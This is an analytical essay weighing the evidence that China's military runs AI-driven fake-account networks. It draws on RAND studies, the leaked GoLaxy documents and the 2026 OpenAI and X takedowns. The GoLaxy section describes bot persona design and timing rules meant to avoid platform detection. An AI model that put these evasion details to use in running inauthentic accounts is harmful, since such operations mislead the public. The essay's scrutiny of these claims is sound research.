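RAND argues that the PLA had the intent before it had the technology, and that the technology now exists. The argument has some support. PLA authors have written about making "synthetic information", meaning fake content built from some real material, since at least 2005, and have stayed interested through several generations of tools. PLA researchers have also been willing to work with LLMs. Zhang, Li and colleagues made a military model, ChatBIT, by further training a version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 dialogue records, and two of the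 researchers worked at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. But they built ChatBIT to answer questions about military affairs, so it is evidence of interest in LLMs, not of interest in using them to run fake accounts.

The PLA also has a political reason to hesitate, which RAND takes seriously. Even covert Chinese campaigns tend to stay within the Party's approved talking points, and an LLM may not. Zhou and his co-authors, who were enthusiastic about ChatGPT bots, reported that when they asked ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from, it answered "China". Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the PLA might avoid generative AI for fear of a backlash from within the system, or might spend time building politically reliable models that would probably perform worse.

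He says in his testimony that there is no direct evidence that the PLA has adopted generative AI for influence operations, and offers three possible explanations: adoption may not show up in open sources, the PLA may be slow, or may have "decided generative AI is not worth pursuing". Yet six pages later he treats adoption in cyber operations as a given, and tells the commission that only its speed and success are in doubt.

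The two passages are partly compatible, because the first is about early 2024, the second is about the future, and "cyber operations" covers more than influence. An army could also reject a technology one year and adopt it the next. But the second passage rules out a possibility that the first leaves open, and his reason is the Party's emphasis on AI "in general". That emphasis makes it likely that the PLA will use generative AI for something, but it is much weaker evidence that the PLA will use it for fake accounts.

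In the testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga also draws a more modest conclusion from Li's work than the 2023 paper did, about the PLA's "likely readiness" instead of its intent. Li's papers are better evidence of readiness than of intent, because they show that people near the PLA had worked out what such a system would need.

### How strongly RAND and the press put it

RAND's confidence varies a good deal from text to text.

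| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Marcellino and colleagues, September 2023 | Li illustrates "what the PLA may be dreaming of" |
| Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino, October 2023 | Li is "the ultimate insider" and his articles are "a harbinger" of a flood of operations |
| RAND commentary, November 2023 | China's plan "is obvious, if you know where to look" |
| Beauchamp-Mustafaga, February 2024 | "no direct evidence" of adoption, but a question of "how quickly" |
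| Full study, October 2024, as Yang quotes it | The Party is "clearly interested in leveraging AI" |
| RAND newsletter, October 2024 | Li "may be" the leading expert and "may also be an advocate" |

The strongest wording is in the two commentaries for general readers. Both appeared within about two months of the 2023 paper, and neither adds evidence that the PLA had made a decision. The TIME piece argues that Li is "no outlier" because he is an insider. This doesn't follow, since an insider can still have unusual ideas. Li looks typical because other PLA authors have written similar things.

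The newsletter's "may" is oddly placed. Li's standing as the military's leading expert is open to doubt, but he has plainly argued for networks of social bots. The "may" is fair only if it refers to running them with generative AI in particular. A month later, *Generative AI's Potential Role in Information Warfare* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Marcellino and Narayanan, 2024) again discussed how the Chinese military "may adopt" the technology.

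Newspapers generally dropped the caution. In 2018 two researchers at Base 311 recommended a patient way of working on Facebook. From their article, Marcellino and colleagues at RAND concluded in 2023 that "the PLA is interested in" a long-term, potentially high-impact form of astroturfing, thereby attributing two researchers' advice to the PLA. The Washington Times (2023) then went further, reporting that the PLA "wants" a long-term, high-impact way to run digital media campaigns.

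The same newspaper's article on the full study says Li "is leading the Chinese military into adopting AI". It also quotes the study as saying that the PLA and probably other parts of the state "have expressed interest in developing such a capability". Neither this article nor Yang's quotes anyone outside RAND on whether Li's papers support its conclusion.

### The picture in 2026

RAND returned to the PLA's views on AI in March 2026. Wang and colleagues found that the vast majority of the AI research they reviewed, from January 2024 to July 2025, was about weapons, getting weapons to work together, and "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Logistics came a distant second. They left influence operations to future research, but noted that the PLA already has a considerable literature on the subject.

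This is weak evidence that the PLA cares more about missiles than about fake accounts, though it may. Wang and colleagues chose to focus on weapons and logistics partly because earlier RAND work had covered influence. They also reviewed mainly engineering journals, so they were likely to find mostly engineering research. Their 16 journals do not include *National Defense Technology*, where Li publishes, or *Military Correspondent*, where Long and Zhou argued for bots.

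They did search *PLA Daily*, which had carried several of the 2023 articles on generative AI and opinion. During the period they covered, the newspaper ran one or two articles a month on AI and kill chains, so that subject at least has steady official attention.

They also found no PLA articles specifically about making AI politically reliable. If the PLA were preparing to let language models post on its behalf, one would expect articles on how to keep those posts in line with the Party's positions. Wang and colleagues suggest that PLA authors may assume any AI the military uses will already meet the Party's political requirements, but they say this needs more research.

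## Do the papers show that the PLA has such a system in use?

The papers don't show that the PLA has such a system in use. In his February 2024 testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga relied on the US Defense Department in taking it as established that the PLA runs influence operations online, but he lacked direct evidence that it uses generative AI to do so.

Eight months later, Smith and colleagues judged in the full study that China likely has the capacity to make Li's system operational. This is compatible with the earlier statement, because China could have the programmers, models and money to build the system without any unit having it, knowing how to work it and being able to use it when ordered to. The capacity is also easy to acquire by now, since a private company with a few ChatGPT accounts can do much of what Li described in 2019.

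According to the Washington Times, the RAND study found that the PLA is already conducting three types of operations against the United States, apparently the Three Warfares, and that AI tools are greatly increasing their impact. In its own newsletter on the study, RAND more carefully described China's results as "limited so far" and said that generative AI "could" improve them.

### From a paper to a fielded capability

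A good deal of work lies between a journal article and a system that a military unit can use. The public evidence that the PLA has done this work is uneven:

1. Somebody has to build a prototype. Li and Gong tuned a text generator, but RAND reports no trial of several agents carrying out an order together.
2. Somebody has to test it. Chinese researchers are building simulated publics for this purpose. A simulation is a much easier setting than Facebook, where the platform is trying to remove the accounts.
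3. The PLA has to buy or commission it. Military and intelligence units typically don't publish the details of their purchases, as Ohlberg (2026), in *Outsourcing Influence*, a study for the German Marshall Fund, points out. Most of the public information comes from sellers. Beijing TRS, for example, names defence-related units among its customers and also sells a system for managing online commentators, but Ohlberg could not tell whether those units use that product.
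4. The operators need accounts, devices and internet addresses that look right for each persona. The 2018 guide to Facebook shows that people at Base 311 had thought about running accounts, but not how many they had.
5. A unit has to train with the system. Base 311 is the obvious candidate. RAND cites no exercise or training programme that involves AI-run personas.
6. Somebody has to decide what the machine may say. RAND's 2026 review found no PLA articles on making military AI politically reliable.
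7. Outsiders have to catch the PLA using the system and show that it was the PLA. Taiwan accused the PLA of social media interference in 2018 but published no proof.
8. Somebody has to measure the effect. Beauchamp-Mustafaga calls the effect of the 2018 interference "very uncertain".

The PLA or its suppliers would have to do the first six things on the list to have such a system in use, and the evidence for most of them is thin. The last two items concern what outsiders can find out, so the PLA could have a system in use without them.

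### How much does the silence mean?

The lack of public information is equally consistent with a secret programme and with no programme. Beauchamp-Mustafaga writes that some in the PLA "could be working toward deployment outside the public eye". This is possible, but the same could be said of almost any military technology, so it is not evidence that the PLA has such a system in use.

The lack of public reports of such a system is only limited evidence that the PLA isn't using one, because outsiders are not good at spotting these operations and have had few opportunities to do so. When X announced in August 2026 that it had found a Chinese bot farm, DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* described this as the platform's "First Public Takedown in Years". AI companies can see only what people do with their own models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting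 AI debates in the US* (2026) repeats the company's earlier finding that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" favours Chinese open-weight models. An operator can download these models and run them locally, so OpenAI would have no record of a PLA unit using them this way.

Ohlberg writes that Chinese military organisations have been "researching and likely deploying" social media manipulation systems for years. She appears to link to RAND's study of Li for this claim, so her judgement probably doesn't independently support RAND's.

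### Taiwan's accusation in 2018

Taiwanese officials, including some from the National Security Bureau, named the Strategic Support Force as the main organisation behind social media disinformation in the 2018 local elections. *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun, 2021) reports that they put its strength at around 300,000 people. That figure presumably covers the whole branch, and it doesn't measure how many people, if any, were posting on Facebook.

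Taiwan's government never published its evidence, or an assessment comparable to the one US intelligence agencies released on Russian interference after the 2016 presidential election. A parliamentary committee's report in May 2019 dealt mainly with countermeasures. The accusation could still be true, since intelligence agencies often withhold evidence to protect their sources, but nobody outside the government can check it.

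Base 311's publications give some circumstantial support to the idea that the PLA has such a system in use. Its staff began writing about Taiwanese social media in 2011, at first as an aid to radio propaganda. In 2015 they studied how Ko Wen-je had used social media to win the Taipei mayoral election. In May 2016, after the Democratic Progressive Party won the presidency, they called for more "online public opinion intervention". They wanted mainland scholars to join Taiwanese online media and act as opinion leaders there.

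Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Drun conclude from this record that the PLA prepared for a covert campaign in 2018 and "may have executed" one. The evidence for preparation is strong, at least for planning on paper. The evidence for execution is weaker, and one of their best sources also counts against it. In October 2018, weeks before the vote, researchers from Base 311 and the National University of Defense Technology complained of "little research" on technology for operating on mainstream social platforms, which suggests that they did not yet have a good system for it.

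Li published his agent model in June 2019, after the 2018 elections. Interference in those elections would show that the PLA was willing to manipulate social media, but paid commenters and simple bots could have carried it out.

Attribution is much easier when the PLA acts openly. In 2016 Taiwan in effect accused the PLA Air Force of disinformation over a photograph the air force itself had posted, which showed Chinese bombers near what looked like Jade Mountain, Taiwan's highest peak.

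### What GoLaxy claimed

The strongest evidence that PLA units have used something like Li's system is in leaked documents from GoLaxy, a company with no known connection to Li. The New York Times reported on the documents in August 2025, a year and a half after Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony. GoLaxy grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body. Ohlberg notes that the company's chairman is also the institute's deputy director.

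The documents include two presentation scripts about a system called GoPro, which the team describes as "intelligent propaganda". In one, the speaker says that some of GoPro's "technical results" have been deployed and put to use (*bushu yingyong*) at the State Council's Hong Kong and Macao Affairs Office, the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence bureau of the PLA's Joint Staff Department, and front-line units of the Strategic Support Force. According to the speaker, these bodies received technical support for monitoring and analysing events and for guiding opinion.

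This claim would be direct evidence of PLA use if it were reliable. The script is undated, but it refers to Hong Kong's national security law as recent, which puts it at about 2020. The speaker was asking leaders of the Academy for support, and so had a reason to make the system sound important. The documents contain no confirmation from a customer.

"Some technical results" could also mean only the software that collects and analyses posts, not the bots. The team was much further along with collection than with bots. In a progress note on profiling users, it counts more than 32 million Twitter accounts in its database, including over 170,000 that it thought belonged to people in Hong Kong. In the second script, which also refers to the security law as recent, the speaker puts the number of humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms at several hundred.

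In that second script, which is generally more sober, the speaker says that the team has no state project or funding behind it yet, that it has taken only the first step of a long march, and that GoPro still falls short of what the country needs for "online public opinion struggle" abroad. In its plan for 2021, the team set aside 2020 and 2021 to settle the system's basic form, and 2022 and 2023 to establish who its core users were. If front-line military units had been using the product regularly, the team would probably have known who its core users were already. Together, the documents fit a trial of some components with PLA units better than they fit a fielded system.

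One set of slides proposes attaching the team to a "base" and a "bureau", which would give the team real tasks while it gathered open-source intelligence for them. The names are masked. The PLA has many bases, and nothing else in the slides indicates that this one is "311".

GoPro resembles Li's design. It gives each persona a nationality, language, time zone, interests and political leaning, and matches the account's behaviour to them. It can continue a text that a person has begun, or turn one draft into several versions with the same meaning. A central platform schedules the posting. The developers also dealt with practical problems that Li's five functions leave out. A note from November 2020 specifies that each bot must wait at least five minutes after a post before doing anything else, and must space its likes and follows hours apart, partly because the team had too few internet addresses.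 The same note allows several bots to publish one message simultaneously, although such repetition makes bot networks easier to detect.

None of this shows that GoLaxy was following Li. The scripts and the 2021 plan don't mention him, and anyone who wants to run believable fake accounts will need personas, varied text and a schedule. If the PLA does have such a system, it may have come from a supplier that never used Li's work.

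Later documents show GoLaxy still mainly monitoring opinion and giving advice. In a weekly report on Taiwanese opinion dated 1 December 2023, six weeks before the island's presidential election, the company recommends mobilising an "online army" to counter the ruling party's attacks on the opposition. The report doesn't name the client or record whether anybody took the advice. In March 2024 the company wrote a specification for a monitoring system with a ready-made template for following the US presidential election. The specification has sections on search, analysis and reports, but none on posting.

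Ohlberg's study describes GoLaxy as part of a large industry. Chinese government bodies at every level pay companies to monitor opinion about them, and many of those companies also sell tools for steering it. Most systems still depend on human operators. Fully autonomous ones "seem to be still largely in a testing phase", she writes, and researchers who examined the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files found them at an early stage of development. The company had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money. Her account dates from April 2026, so the weaker technology of 2020 can't explain the limits she describes.

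### The operations that OpenAI and X found

In June 2026 OpenAI reported banning two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of the first group wrote short comments and made cartoons blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills in the United States. OpenAI thinks they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. They also used ChatGPT to write code to automate logins and to edit their work reports.

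One of those reports, about Facebook, recommended creating trustworthy personas with daily lives, establishing each account with lifestyle posts, and having accounts interact to spread a message while keeping it looking spontaneous. Two Base 311 researchers gave similar advice in 2018, and RAND feared the PLA would do something similar with generative AI. Yet the operators were probably contractors for provincial officials, so a network's resemblance to PLA writings is poor evidence that the PLA is behind it.

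The second group produced comments and cartoons about American tariffs and technology policy, along with attacks on Chinese dissidents. Its operators used terms typical of China's police system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. OpenAI doesn't link either group to the PLA or to Li.

Neither group had much success. OpenAI put the activity in Category One, the lowest level on a scale of how far influence operations spread, because it stayed on one platform and within its own network. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement.

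Two months later, on 27 August, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. Only 200 of the accounts were posting about AI and energy policy. X did not identify an operator, but it linked the accounts to OpenAI's findings, according to the technology site TweakTown.

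Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, then searched an archive of suspended accounts for the posts, using "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*). He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said.

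OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, so the two announcements probably describe one campaign rather than provide separate evidence of growing Chinese activity. As far as anyone has shown, the campaign used AI only to write comments and draw cartoons. Neither company reports a network of agents that received orders and adapted to opinion by themselves.

Linvill's result covers fewer than a third of the 200 accounts and only a tiny part of the bot farm. X had also been very quick to suspend the accounts he found, and accounts that survive longer may do better. But no one has produced evidence of a larger effect. The OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X*, an entry in an incident database, classes the case as harm that has already happened. An AI wrote the entry, which bases this classification on the accounts being active and influencing narratives but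 includes no measurement of anyone's opinion.

### Evidence on effects

Some other Chinese operations have reached more people. Beauchamp-Mustafaga cites a September 2023 report in which Microsoft found that suspected Chinese accounts had begun using AI-made images around March and that real users engaged with these more than with earlier material. He also cites the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found a pro-China YouTube campaign with AI voiceovers and an "unusually large audience". In January 2024 Taiwanese officials accused the Ministry of State Security of making videos with AI voices and fake presenters to attack President Tsai Ing-wen, but those reportedly got little attention. He does not report a link to the PLA in any of the three cases.

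AI can help an operation find an audience, though not necessarily persuade it. Even if the data centre campaign had spread, researchers would have found it hard to separate the bots' influence from opposition that was growing anyway, because many Americans were already worried about their electricity bills.

Weak results don't show that the PLA has stayed out of this kind of work. Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that Beijing keeps spending on influence operations despite their poor record, and suggests that officials may do so because they think Xi wants it. A PLA unit could buy a system like Li's for the same reason and keep it running whether or not it persuaded anyone.
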